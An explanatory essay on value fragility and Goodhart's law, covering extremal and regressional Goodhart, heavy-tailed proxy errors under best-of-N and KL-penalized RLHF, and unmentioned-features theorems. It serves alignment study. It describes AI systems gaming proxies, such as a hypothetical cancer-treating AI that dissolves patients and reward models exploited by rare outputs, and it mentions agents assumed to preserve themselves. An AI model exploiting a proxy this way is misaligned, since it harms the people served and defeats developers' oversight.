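# Whether the best outcomes lie in the extremes where proxies and true value come apart

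## The claim that strong optimization loses most of the value, and the premises it needs

Value fragility is roughly the claim that if a very capable agent reshapes the world to serve a slightly wrong goal, the result will be worth little by the standards of the agent's designers. The claim comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. If it is true, a nearly correct goal may be hardly better than a badly wrong one once the agent is powerful enough. If it is false, designers have some room for error, and the next question is how much.

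Suppose a couple want somewhere pleasant to live, but pleasantness is hard to compare across advertisements, so they choose by floor area. The true value, V, is how good a home would be for them. The proxy, U, is floor area, which they optimize in place of V. The base distribution is the spread of flats for sale in their town before anyone has picked among them. Across this distribution the proxy works tolerably well, because larger flats tend to be nicer.

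Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours high-scoring options over typical ones. The pressure is slight if the couple take the larger of two flats, and considerable if they take the largest of two hundred. Suppose they instead give their savings to a builder and tell him only to produce as many square metres as the money will buy, anywhere he likes. He can go well beyond what is on the market, and the building that best fits his instruction is probably an unheated shed on cheap land a long way from any road. Goodhart's law is the usual name for this tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. Writers commonly distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, and the shed illustrates the extremal kind, in which the relation between U and V changes far from the familiar cases.

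### The four premises

Let x be the state with the highest proxy score, and y the state with the highest true value, among all the states of the world an optimizer could bring about. The argument for a large loss of value needs four premises.

- P1. A powerful optimizer drives the world toward x, or toward states that score nearly as high.
- P2. Those states are extreme, meaning that they are unlike the states in which anyone checked U against V.
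- P3. In extreme states U and V diverge, so that a very high U is no longer good evidence of a high V.
- P4. The divergence costs most of the achievable value. If a worthless world counts as zero, V(x) is a small fraction of V(y).

Any one of these premises can be false while the others are true. P1 fails if the builder is lazy, or if the couple tell him to stop at a hundred square metres. P2 fails if the highest-scoring thing he can build is an ordinary house, perhaps because the planning office permits only one design. P3 fails if the couple's score is a good measure of every house he could build, say because it also counts warmth, light and distance from work. P4 fails if what he builds is worse than the best home for the money but still a decent place to live.

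People often pass from P3 to P4 without noticing the step. "Diverge" covers any shortfall, from a trivial one to a total one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument that would close the gap, and in *An even deeper atheism* Carlsmith reports that the closest thing he has found is the literature on extremal Goodhart. His reconstruction goes as follows. The right utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and a slightly wrong one correlate within some restricted set of options. Extreme optimization searches a much larger set, and there the correlation breaks down. Learning that a state has the maximum U therefore tells us nothing about its V, and the best estimate of its V is the average over the whole larger set:

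E[V | U is maximal] = E[V]

If a random arrangement of matter and energy is worth almost nothing, P4 follows immediately.

That equation, however, is the strongest possible form of P3, because it requires the correlation to vanish, while P3 as stated requires only that it weaken. If some of the correlation remains in the larger set, the expected V at the proxy's maximum is above the average, possibly far above, and something else must establish how large the loss is. Carlsmith does not regard the argument as airtight, and he thinks its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the correlation fails.

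The main reply is to accept the first three premises and dispute P4. Perhaps value is concave (each further unit of a good thing adds less than the one before), bounded (no outcome exceeds some limit), or satiable (a modest amount of resources takes value practically to its limit). In any of these cases, a world with far less of the good things than the best one may be nearly as good, just as a comfortable flat might give the couple most of what the finest house would. Some outcomes would still be bad, since the shed is cold however quickly the couple tire of extra space. So the reply also requires that the proxy's optimum retain a reasonable amount of whatever people cannot do without.

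### Extreme scores, extreme states and the true optimum

An extreme score is a proxy value far above what the base distribution usually yields, and it can occur in a familiar state of the world. The largest of two hundred flats might have three times the usual floor area and still have windows, a boiler and neighbours. A flat that has just burned out is in an extreme state, but its floor area is unremarkable. Selecting more strongly from a fixed pool raises the score but cannot produce anything outside the pool. P2 is about states, so it applies only to an optimizer that can build new things or search far past the options people have looked at. Findings about top scorers in a fixed pool do not settle what happens with such an optimizer, nor does an argument about strange new states show that the top of an ordinary list is bad.

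Whether x, the best state by the proxy, is extreme is a separate question from whether y, the truly best state, is extreme. *Edge instantiation*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum, argues that the maximum of most utility functions people might write down lies at a "weird extreme" of the possible solutions. But it adds that if human values were simple enough to specify completely, the most extreme strategy by that specification would be the one we wanted. The harm therefore comes from maximizing a proxy that differs from true value, rather than from extremity itself.

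If y is also an extreme state, such as a civilization so unlike ours that nobody alive could picture it, then staying among familiar states avoids the disaster at x but may also give up most of the value the future could have held. If y is fairly ordinary, or some fairly ordinary state is nearly as valuable, staying among familiar states gives up little. P1 to P4 are compatible with both possibilities.

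### Where the claim comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the claim its best-known form in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argues that a future "will contain almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail, along with the standards people use to revise their morality. He accepts that a good future could be very strange, with beings who look nothing like him, whose pleasures he could not empathize with and whose objectives he could not understand. Such a future is already an extreme state in the sense of P2. If the inheritance fails, he expects a dull universe "tiled with paperclips".

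He supports this with three imagined minds, each of which has nearly all of human value and lacks one piece.

The first agent lacks boredom, the human dislike of repetition. It finds a single highly optimized experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. The second has the right feelings but doesn't require them to be about anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. The third cares about everything humans care about except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this last case is possible. He concludes that more than one "single blow" would destroy all the value, though not every blow would. In a companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, he puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities where losing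 just one would lose most of the future's expected value.

Yudkowsky thinks high intelligence would not by itself make a mind dislike repetition. An agent that maximizes expected utility has a reason to explore, since it may find something better, but most such agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then spend nearly all their time exploiting the best option found so far. He attributes the human appetite for novelty for its own sake to the peculiar way we evolved. More generally, he thinks valuable things exist because some goal system that values them acts to create them, and if no such system remains, nothing else will bring them back.

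These cases are best read as support for P4. They take P1 and P2 for granted, since each mind already controls everything within reach and optimizes without limit. Yudkowsky says that the full defence depends on most of what he had written on the blog Overcoming Bias, and that he is only delivering the conclusion. Katja Grace, whose objection Carlsmith passes on, points out that the cases are quite specific sorts of "slightly different". Each deletes an entire component of value, which is different from keeping every component with some of them a little distorted. Yudkowsky elsewhere makes the broader claim, which Carlsmith quotes, that if one mutates an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of the result falls off rapidly. The three imagined minds give no evidence about how rapidly value falls as the distortion grows.

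The claim also involves an ethical dispute. Carlsmith notes that a decent number of people, including some of his friends, endorse a future of endlessly repeated optimal experience, or of blissful lives inside experience machines. They would think Yudkowsky's first two minds produce something splendid. Whether those examples show a near-total loss depends on which view of value is right, and we can't settle that with a theorem about optimization.

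Yudkowsky returned to the boredom case with Nate Soares in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* describes a superintelligence that has every human value except a preference for novelty, and that repeats the same "best" day forever. They don't think this outcome is plausible, since engineers skilled enough to get that close would almost surely be able to stop the system before it got out of control. They use the example to argue that acting nicely 95 percent of the time doesn't make an AI 95 percent nice, or mean that it would give humans a proportionate share of the future. In their view, giving a machine some human values is very different from giving it all of them at a low weight. A machine with all of them might act on human concerns once it had met its other goals, but if some are missing,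 there may be no human concerns for it to act on.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that designers would not have to list every human desire and assign each a weight, a point that readers of the 2009 essay could easily miss. Designers could in principle build an AI that aims at whatever humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this far beyond present methods, but it means that fragility, even if real, does not make success impossible.

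In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), his review of the book, the economist Robin Hanson argues that its reasoning applies to any descendants who change through training or selection, including human ones, so we would have to expect them to be joyless and murderous too. He doubts that happiness is rare among possible minds, that a mind's training tells us nothing about what it will want later, and that all our influence must come early. This is a good objection to any version of the argument that allows arbitrarily small differences in values to be ruinous. But it does not show which premise is false, and someone could accept the conclusion about descendants and worry about them as well.

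Carlsmith had already asked why, if tiny differences in values are fatal, classical utilitarians wouldn't split into factions with slightly different conceptions of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' ideal universe as no better than paperclips. He does not believe most people would see each other's ideal universes this way, and he thinks many humans would do far better than paperclips if they had the power. If the extremal argument is weaker between humans than its general statement implies, that suggests it may be weaker for some AIs too.

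### Carlsmith's definitions and the question of extremity

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, proposes two definitions of the claim. In the first, if two agents' values differ slightly after each has reflected on them, then optimizing the future very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, make it quite low in value by the other's. The second drops reflection and compares value systems directly. If systems A and B differ even slightly, intense optimization for A produces a future that is poor by the standard of B. With U as A and V as B, this second version is the conclusion of P1 to P4.

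He separates this from the claim that agents with slightly different psychologies will end up with at least somewhat different values after reflection. The two claims are independent. A wide range of people might converge on the same values, even if any remaining difference would be disastrous under intense optimization. Or reflection might lead people to widely different values that all recommend much the same future. A person should expect to find a stranger's ideal future nearly worthless only if both claims hold.

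Value fragility, as defined, does not hold for every pair of value systems. Carlsmith's counterexample is "make at least one paperclip" and "maximize paperclips", since a world that is ideal for the maximizer also satisfies the modest goal. The reverse is not true, so fragility can run in only one direction. Fragility also applies much less to moral views concerned mainly with preventing suffering, because a universe of paperclips contains no suffering. And an agent that gives some weight to how things go by another's values may, in optimizing for its own, also produce outcomes that are good by those values.

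Another doubt about P1 concerns the word "intensely". Carlsmith treats it as a substantive question whether real agents, even superintelligent ones, would optimize in the way the argument imagines. The standard paperclip maximizer values each additional resource as much as the last, cares about the whole future without limit, and wants exactly one kind of thing. An AI could lack any of these features. It might, for instance, get 99 percent of the utility available to it from a small stock of resources, which would change its incentives considerably.

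Carlsmith also asks whether the optimization has to be extreme. It seems not to for human values and paperclips, since even half-hearted pursuit of one produces very little of the other. But these are far from being *slightly* different values, and he worries that constant use of the example biases the discussion. He suggests imagining instead an AI that tries to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" with somewhat flawed concepts of all three. It is much less clear how hard this AI would have to optimize, and in what circumstances, before its behaviour departed radically from that of an AI with the right concepts. It is similarly unclear for average and total utilitarianism, which rank outcomes by average and by summed welfare, because mild pursuit of either, or pursuit within a limited set of options, can lead to much the same actions.

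He tentatively thinks the argument needs some extremity, because extremity is supposed to break correlations that hold under milder pursuit. The paperclip case had hardly any correlation to break, but the wonky assistant case has a lot, so the argument depends more on P3 in the assistant case.

Carlsmith does not claim to have settled how fragile value is. He thinks people's sense that it is fragile comes largely from vivid examples like Yudkowsky's and abstract arguments like the extremal one, and that neither is enough in its present form to establish when to expect fragility. He asks for a more rigorous account of the conditions that produce it and of how much optimization each kind of difference in values can withstand.

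## Choosing the highest score from a fixed pool: light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Carlsmith's reconstruction leaves open how fast a proxy diverges from true value as selection gets stronger. This is easiest to study in a fixed pool of options, such as the flats already for sale in the couple's town, because P2 plays no part there and any loss of true value must come from picking high scores.

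### Lewis's ellipse

The fastest servers in tennis are good players but seldom the best ones. Gregory Lewis collects cases like this in his essay *Why the tails come apart* and asks why a predictor that works across a population seems to fail at the top. Hidden trade-offs may explain some cases. Extremely tall basketball players, for example, may lose too much agility. Lewis guesses that such trade-offs are common, but he thinks the pattern is too widespread for them to explain all of it.

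His own explanation is geometric. Each option is a point on a graph, with its score on the horizontal axis and its outcome on the vertical one. If the two are correlated, but not perfectly, the points form a rough ellipse that slopes upward. The end of the ellipse is rounded, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest one. A weaker correlation makes the ellipse fatter and moves these two points further apart. If the correlation is very strong or the sample is small, the same option may well have both the highest score and the best outcome.

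Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, two independent and normally distributed traits. The model has ten people who are four standard deviations above average in intelligence and about 500 who are three above. Only about one person in 44 is at least two standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, so the ten probably include nobody like that, while the 500 should include about eleven. Each of those eleven is richer than someone who is four above in intelligence and average in conscientiousness. The richest person therefore probably comes from the 500, even though the ten are richer on average and neither trait reduces the other.

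Lewis points out that the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Some other option is probably better, but nobody knows which one.

### How much true value the top scorer has when errors are normal

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the link between a proxy and a goal. Regressional Goodhart occurs because anyone who selects on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. The builder's shed is an example of extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal, like a teacher who raises grades without teaching anything. Adversarial Goodhart requires other people with their own goals. In the usual example, British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it.

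Lewis's ellipse is a case of regressional Goodhart, for which Manheim and Garrabrant give a simple model:

U = V + X

Here X is normally distributed noise. An option with a very high score U probably has a high true value V, but it probably also has a high X, so V is predictably lower than U. They think no choice of metric can avoid this, since every metric is inexact.

If V and X are both normal and independent of each other, the size of the shortfall is easy to work out. Let r be the correlation between U and V, and measure both in standard deviations from their averages. An option that scores u then has an expected true value of r × u. Lewis's example is a score four standard deviations up that predicts an outcome only two up. (He calls this an R-square of 0.5, but his geometry gives r = 0.5, which means that the score explains a quarter of the variance and not half.)

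If r = 0.8, the highest-scoring of 1,000 options scores about 3.2 on average and has an expected true value of about 2.6. The highest-scoring of a million scores about 4.9 and has an expected true value of about 3.9. The gap between score and true value grows from about 0.6 to about 1.0, but the chooser still gains by searching the larger pool. The options with the highest true value in the two pools would average about 3.2 and 4.9, so choosing by the proxy achieves about 80 percent of the possible improvement over an average option in both cases. This is a mild form of P3 and does not support P4.

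### Why a heavy-tailed error changes the answer

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Financial returns are a standard example. A normal distribution is light-tailed, and its tail shrinks so fast that extremely large values almost never occur.

In this example, V is still normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between U and V is still 0.8, but the error X now follows a power law. The probability that X exceeds x is (0.87/x)³ for every x above 0.87, so most errors are small and a few are huge. The table gives the average true value of the options selected for high U, where zero is the value of an average option.

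| Options kept | Average V, normal error | Average V, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Top thousandth | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Top millionth | 4.0 | 0.03 |

Under mild selection, the kind of error in the proxy hardly matters. Under stronger selection, the values in the power-law column fall almost back to where they started, although the correlation across the whole pool is the same in both columns.

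When errors follow a power law, a high enough score is almost no evidence of a high V. Compare an excellent option, two standard deviations above average in true value, with an average one. Under normal error, the cutoff for the top thousandth is a U of about 3.9, so the excellent option needs an error of 1.9 and the average option needs 3.9. Normal errors of 3.9 are so rare here that the excellent option is about 50,000 times as likely to make the cutoff. Under the power law, options with huge errors raise the cutoff to about 8.9. The excellent option now needs an error of 6.9 and the average one needs 8.9, and the excellent option is only about twice as likely to make it. For the top millionth, the cutoff is about 87, and the excellent option is only 7 percent more likely to make it. Two extra units of true value hardly matter when an option still needs an error of 85, so the distribution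 of V among the selected options is close to that of the whole pool.

In their post *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain the same thing by comparing the probabilities of different ways to reach a very high total of X + V. If both variables are normal, the most likely way is a moderately high value of each, because an extreme value of either is disproportionately unlikely. If the tails are heavy, the most likely way is for nearly all of the total to come from one variable, which will be X if X has the heavier tail. The exponential distribution separates the two cases. In a plot of X against V, lines of equal probability bulge outward when the tails are lighter than exponential and bend inward when they are heavier. Lewis says in a footnote that his explanation needs an envelope that bulges outward, so the assumption behind his reassuring picture fails when the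 tails are heavy.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) derives how fast this happens in best-of-N selection, where a system generates N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Under heavy-tailed error, the gain in true value over the baseline eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the typical size of the largest error among the N. Under normal error, more samples keep helping, but each further improvement requires far more samples than the last.

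### Weak and strong Goodhart

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved theorems about this for several combinations of distributions. They study the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring fraction of options as that fraction shrinks toward zero. They use the term weak Goodhart if the correlation goes to zero, making further optimization useless, and strong Goodhart if it turns negative, making further optimization harmful. They assume that the error is independent of V, except in one worst-case theorem.

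- If V and the error are both normal, the correlation among top scorers goes to zero, but extremely slowly.
- If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, then past a certain cutoff the correlation is exactly zero and the average V stays on a plateau. For small errors the plateau is close to the maximum.
- If V is uniform and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative. Average V first rises, then drops sharply and returns to the value it had with no selection at all.
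- If both follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is thicker. When V has the thicker tail, the correlation among top scorers goes to one and the proxy gets better under pressure. When the error has the thicker tail, the correlation becomes negative.

They draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case with a bounded goal. Keeping a smaller fraction of the pool than √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation between proxy and goal, may do harm. This threshold is about 48 percent for r = 0.9 and 14 percent for r = 0.99. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is sensitive to its assumptions. In their example with two power laws, where the error had 1/256 of the goal's standard deviation, selection did harm only when it was stricter than about one in four million.

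When the error is independent of V, strong Goodhart is "harmful" only in that it loses the gains from earlier selection. An option with a higher V needs less luck to clear any given cutoff, so it is never less likely to get through. Selecting for a high U therefore can't bring the average V below the average of the whole pool, which is what the chooser would expect from picking at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the result can be even worse when the error is not independent of V. In their setting, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is thicker when V is lower. Extreme scores then come mostly from terrible options, and the expected V goes to minus infinity as selection gets stronger. Measuring the error's average and variance would not reveal this danger.

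El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a small simulation of a recommender system. The system repeatedly offers a user content, represented by a number, and adjusts the number according to whether the user asks for higher or lower. Users get used to what they have already consumed, so their requests drift away from what they really prefer. The proxy underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The version with the best proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

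With normal errors and this same correlation, the top scorer captured about 80 percent of the achievable improvement. Here it gets less than 2 percent of the best available value. That loss is as large as P4 requires, and it occurs in a fixed pool with a good correlation. But the goal in the simulation is very demanding. It gives 100,000 points for each round in which the content matches the user's current preference exactly and only about 100 when it misses by 0.1. A more forgiving measure of satisfaction would have given a smaller loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the example compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice, but they think it suggests that feedback between an algorithm and its users could produce heavy-tailed errors.

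### When the error depends on true value

Independence is a strong assumption. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post called it implausible, because people usually worry about proxies that work in one domain and fail in another. For example, a smile on a human-looking face normally indicates a happy human, but not in a world with far more inanimate copies of humans than humans. One of the two, replying to a different reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, said they assumed independence because they wanted to study regressional Goodhart. He added that he thinks extremal Goodhart is more important overall.

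Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption and worked through two cases. In one, V and X are jointly normal with any covariance, and V has the larger variance. As the cutoff on U rises, the correlation between U and V among the outcomes above it goes to zero, but their expected V still rises without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. Because V has the larger variance, U and V must be positively correlated before selection, so the result means that a jointly normal proxy that starts out useful remains useful.

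In the other case, V follows an exponential distribution and the error follows a power law overall, but large errors occur mainly where V is small. The expected V then falls to its minimum of zero. Oddly, it falls faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail. So when error and value are linked, the thickness of the tail doesn't by itself determine what happens to V. This is a single constructed example, so it doesn't show that the outcome is common. Majka and El-Mhamdi also redefine the earlier terms. They use strong Goodhart to mean that V goes to its minimum, and weak Goodhart to mean that V stays below some level short of its maximum. By these definitions, the independent power-law case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang called strong is weak.

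Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that stronger selection keeps raising true value, V, either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which V is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of V. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options within one standard deviation of average, and exactly zero for all others. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 everywhere, stronger selection would raise V without limit. With no error among the best options, V levels off, because ordinary options with large positive errors outnumber excellent options with equally high scores. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it works out to 1, since the ordinary options with the highest scores come from the top of the ordinary range.) Making the proxy more accurate for good options makes strong selection less useful in this example,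 which is a reason not to rely on intuition when extending results that assume the error is independent of V.

### Why a penalty for straying does not always help

AI developers already have a standard way of limiting optimization pressure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, they train a reward model on human judgments and then train a language model to score well on it. They usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model, which acts as the base distribution. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution P and a base distribution Q is

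KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is heavy-tailed, keeping a model close to the base cannot be relied on to keep it where the reward model is accurate. For any heavy-tailed base distribution with a finite average, there are new distributions with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base.

The proof works by moving a small amount of probability to very high rewards. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ under the base model. A new model behaves just like the base model, except that 1 percent of the time it produces an output with a reward above 1,000. Its average reward is about 15 higher, and its KL divergence from the base model is about 0.15. If it instead produces outputs with rewards above 100,000, but only 0.01 percent of the time, the average still rises by about 15, but the divergence drops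 to about 0.002. The same gain requires less and less divergence as the added rewards become larger and rarer. If the base rewards followed a standard normal distribution, even the version with rewards above 1,000 would have a divergence of about 5,000, because the base model practically never produces such outputs.

If V is light-tailed, a model that barely diverges from the base must have almost the same average V as the base. So the proxy reward can be enormous while true value barely improves, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This result doesn't require V and X to be independent. Their more hopeful result does require independence, and it also assumes that both are light-tailed and that V has no upper limit. Under those conditions, the optimal model's expected V grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty.

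They also proved matching results for simply selecting options that score above a cutoff. Suppose true value V and error X are independent. As the cutoff rises, true value returns to its baseline if X is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter. If the tail of X falls faster than any exponential and V is unbounded, true value rises without limit.

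One reader of the earlier post objected to the word "catastrophic", arguing that ending up no better than before optimization isn't very bad and that a company might even take the result as permission to proceed at full speed. Thomas and Kwa answered that they had borrowed the word from "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for losing one skill while learning another. They added that the baseline could be terrible for a powerful system, if an untargeted action by a superintelligent model would irreversibly put the world in a random state. If so, the harm comes from an assumption about the base distribution, not from the theorem.

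The theorem also does not show that training will find these models. Many different policies achieve a very high penalized reward, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which might let V grow too. They are more pessimistic about setups that hold the divergence at a fixed target, because when a model already earns huge rewards from rare exploits, a decline in its ordinary quality reduces its reward only a little.

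A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* reports a result by Cassidy Laidlaw that replaces KL with chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outcomes much more severely. This penalty bounds the gap between proxy and true reward if the two have a minimum correlation, though it may help in practice only if the base model is already capable. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n selection avoids the severe form of the problem for a class of rewards that includes some heavy tails but no power laws, because the reward it can reach grows only with a power of log n. Developers can also cap the reward, but that is a bad idea where true value is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose capped reward would no longer reflect huge gains or losses.

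### What the tails of real reward models look like

Whether any of this matters for current systems depends partly on what their errors look like. Nobody can observe the errors directly, because that would require knowing V, so Kwa and colleagues measured the distribution of rewards and treated light-tailed rewards as a strong sign of light-tailed errors. (The two could come apart if heavy tails in V and X cancelled out, which they consider unusual.)

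They tested a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium one, Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the small model's rewards looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Starling's rewards also looked approximately normal on 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat, a more realistic base distribution. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would reward highly. A model that produced the best of these sequences 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from Llama and would gain only 0.02 or 0.03 points in average reward. The search did not find the enormous rewards at low KL divergence that the theorem requires.

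This evidence is reassuring, but it covers only two models from 2023 and the sequences that one search method could reach. Kwa and colleagues say they can't rule out a tail heavy enough to matter somewhere among the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Newer evidence also suggests light tails, but it is narrow. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) plots 5,000 rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem, and in both plots the upper tail closely follows a normal curve.

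Estimates like these are easy to get wrong. The Hill estimator, a common tool for measuring how heavy a tail is, uses only the most extreme observations. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) explains that using too few makes the estimate noisy, while using too many mixes in ordinary data, which biases the estimate. False alarms are enough of a problem that *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes a protocol for detecting them.

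Light-tailed errors also don't make real proxies safe to optimize. In training experiments, strongly optimizing a reward model has reduced true quality, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of V. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on V, because outputs that exploit a reward model's mistakes tend to have features people dislike. If they are right, the shape of the tail is not the main problem in current systems.

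### From the theorems to a limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, turn these results into an argument about policy. They first point out that training doesn't produce a model that actually satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, training data are finite and training stops before it finds the optimum. They think many people unknowingly assume the opposite. Nobody can write human preferences down as an exact formula, so the objective is also only a proxy for what the developers want, and there will always be a discrepancy X between the two.

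Maier and colleagues next argue that nobody can know the tail of X, because nobody can express V. Avoiding strong Goodhart would require X to have a thinner tail than V. They think this is unlikely for a general-purpose system, since X can grow along any of the many dimensions the proxy leaves unconstrained. They therefore call strong Goodhart a "plausible default" and argue that developers need a principled limit on optimization, because no one can locate the breaking point in advance. Developers could stop training early to leave a safety margin, or restrict the size of the model. Maier and colleagues expect the failure to be a loss of human control, because they also assume that capable agents tend to preserve themselves and gather resources whatever their goals.

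The argument is weak where it infers that an unknown tail is probably heavy. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions. An unknown tail could also be light, so the inference depends on the number of unconstrained dimensions, which isn't enough to support it. The sum of any fixed number of light-tailed errors is also light-tailed. For the total to be heavy-tailed, at least one component must be heavy-tailed, or the components must combine in some other way, such as by multiplying. Feedback between a system and its users might do this, but the argument would need evidence that it does. The tail is also not entirely unknown, since the measurements on reward models provide some evidence about it, at least for outputs that resemble the ones sampled.

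Even if the tail were heavy, the case for a limit would depend on how bad the result is. In the table above, a chooser who stops at the top tenth gets 1.4 with either kind of error. One who continues to the top millionth gets 4.0 if the error is normal and 0.03 if it follows the power law. If those were the only possibilities, continuing would have the higher expected value unless the power law had a probability above about 65 percent. But if the error depends on V in a way that makes the bad outcome worth −10, stopping is better once that outcome has a probability above about 19 percent. So the recommendation may well be right, but the reason would have to be that strong optimization can do much worse than none, and the theorems imply this only for particular kinds of dependence between error and value.

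Developers also can't know how early to stop if they can't locate the breaking point. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) recommends restraint on formal grounds that don't involve tails, and it has a similar gap. It shows that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that, under certain conditions, however little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy exists with which a sufficiently constrained agent would improve on the present state of the world. This second result, which the paper names Goldilocks' Law, establishes that a useful level of constraint exists, but a developer would still have to find both the level and the proxy.

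## Why a maximized proxy tends to reach extreme states of the world

A couple who choose the largest of two hundred flats at least get one that was built for people to live in, but they have no such assurance if they ask a builder to make a flat as large as possible.

P2 requires the highest-scoring state, x, to be extreme. One reason to expect this is that familiar states are a tiny fraction of those a powerful optimizer could bring about. The state x is familiar only if no unfamiliar state scores higher, which becomes less likely as the optimizer can reach more unfamiliar states. This is a decent argument for P2, but it doesn't show what x looks like or whether it is good.

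### An AI that treats cancer

Suppose developers show an AI records of surgeons cutting out tumours, with a score for how few cancerous cells remained in each patient. They then ask it to treat new patients. It could use a scalpel, as the surgeons did, or remove the tumours more thoroughly with a laser. It could also dissolve the patient in acid, which would score at least as well as the laser because no cancerous cells would remain.

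This is extremal Goodhart. In the records, patients with good scores tended to survive the operation and live for years afterwards, but that relationship doesn't hold when acid is used. The score may not be unusual, since an excellent surgeon might also leave almost no cancerous cells, so a safeguard that checks only for suspiciously high scores could miss the problem.

The laser is as new to the AI as the acid, so novelty alone isn't the trouble either. An AI that avoided everything unfamiliar would stick to the scalpel and could hardly do better than the best human surgeons. The developers might instead ask it to improve the score while keeping the other features of successful operations roughly as they were in the records. That would rule out the acid. But the patients whose operations succeeded may also have complained more about pain, because the others had more serious problems to complain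 about, and more of them developed dementia because they lived longer. An AI that preserved every correlation would keep its patients in some pain and would not reduce their risk of dementia. The records don't show which of these correlations people care about.

### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

The acid example is invented, and someone could invent another in which the best-scoring treatment is harmless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a more general reason for concern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). He wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimizer "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. The score doesn't count changes in that variable as a loss, so if moving it helps the score even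 slightly, the optimizer will keep moving it until something stops it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned this idea into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, and people want more of each one. V depends on all the features, while U depends on only some of them, and the rest are called unmentioned features. A cost function limits which states are possible. It rises with every feature, so increasing any feature uses up resources. Each feature also has a lower bound. The optimizer may change the world by any route, provided that U eventually reaches the highest value the constraints allow.

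They proved that if this process settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. Suppose some unmentioned feature were above its minimum in the final state. The optimizer could reduce it a little, which would free some resources without affecting U, and spend them on a feature that U includes. U would then rise, so the state was not final. In the builder's case, any money spent on insulation could have bought more floor space.

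The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof assumes nothing about V. The goal could be a single feature, and the proxy a different feature that has only been correlated with it in the past. Maximizing the proxy still drives the goal to its minimum if the two compete for resources. This gives a mechanism for P3 by explaining why a correlation that held for years would disappear under optimization.

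Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system that has four features: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement with some effort, so they include only those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, V rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting value. The same happens with every other pair of features. If no feature can go below zero and the proxy is a simple sum, the system ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two. V is then 14.1, while five of each feature would have given 20.

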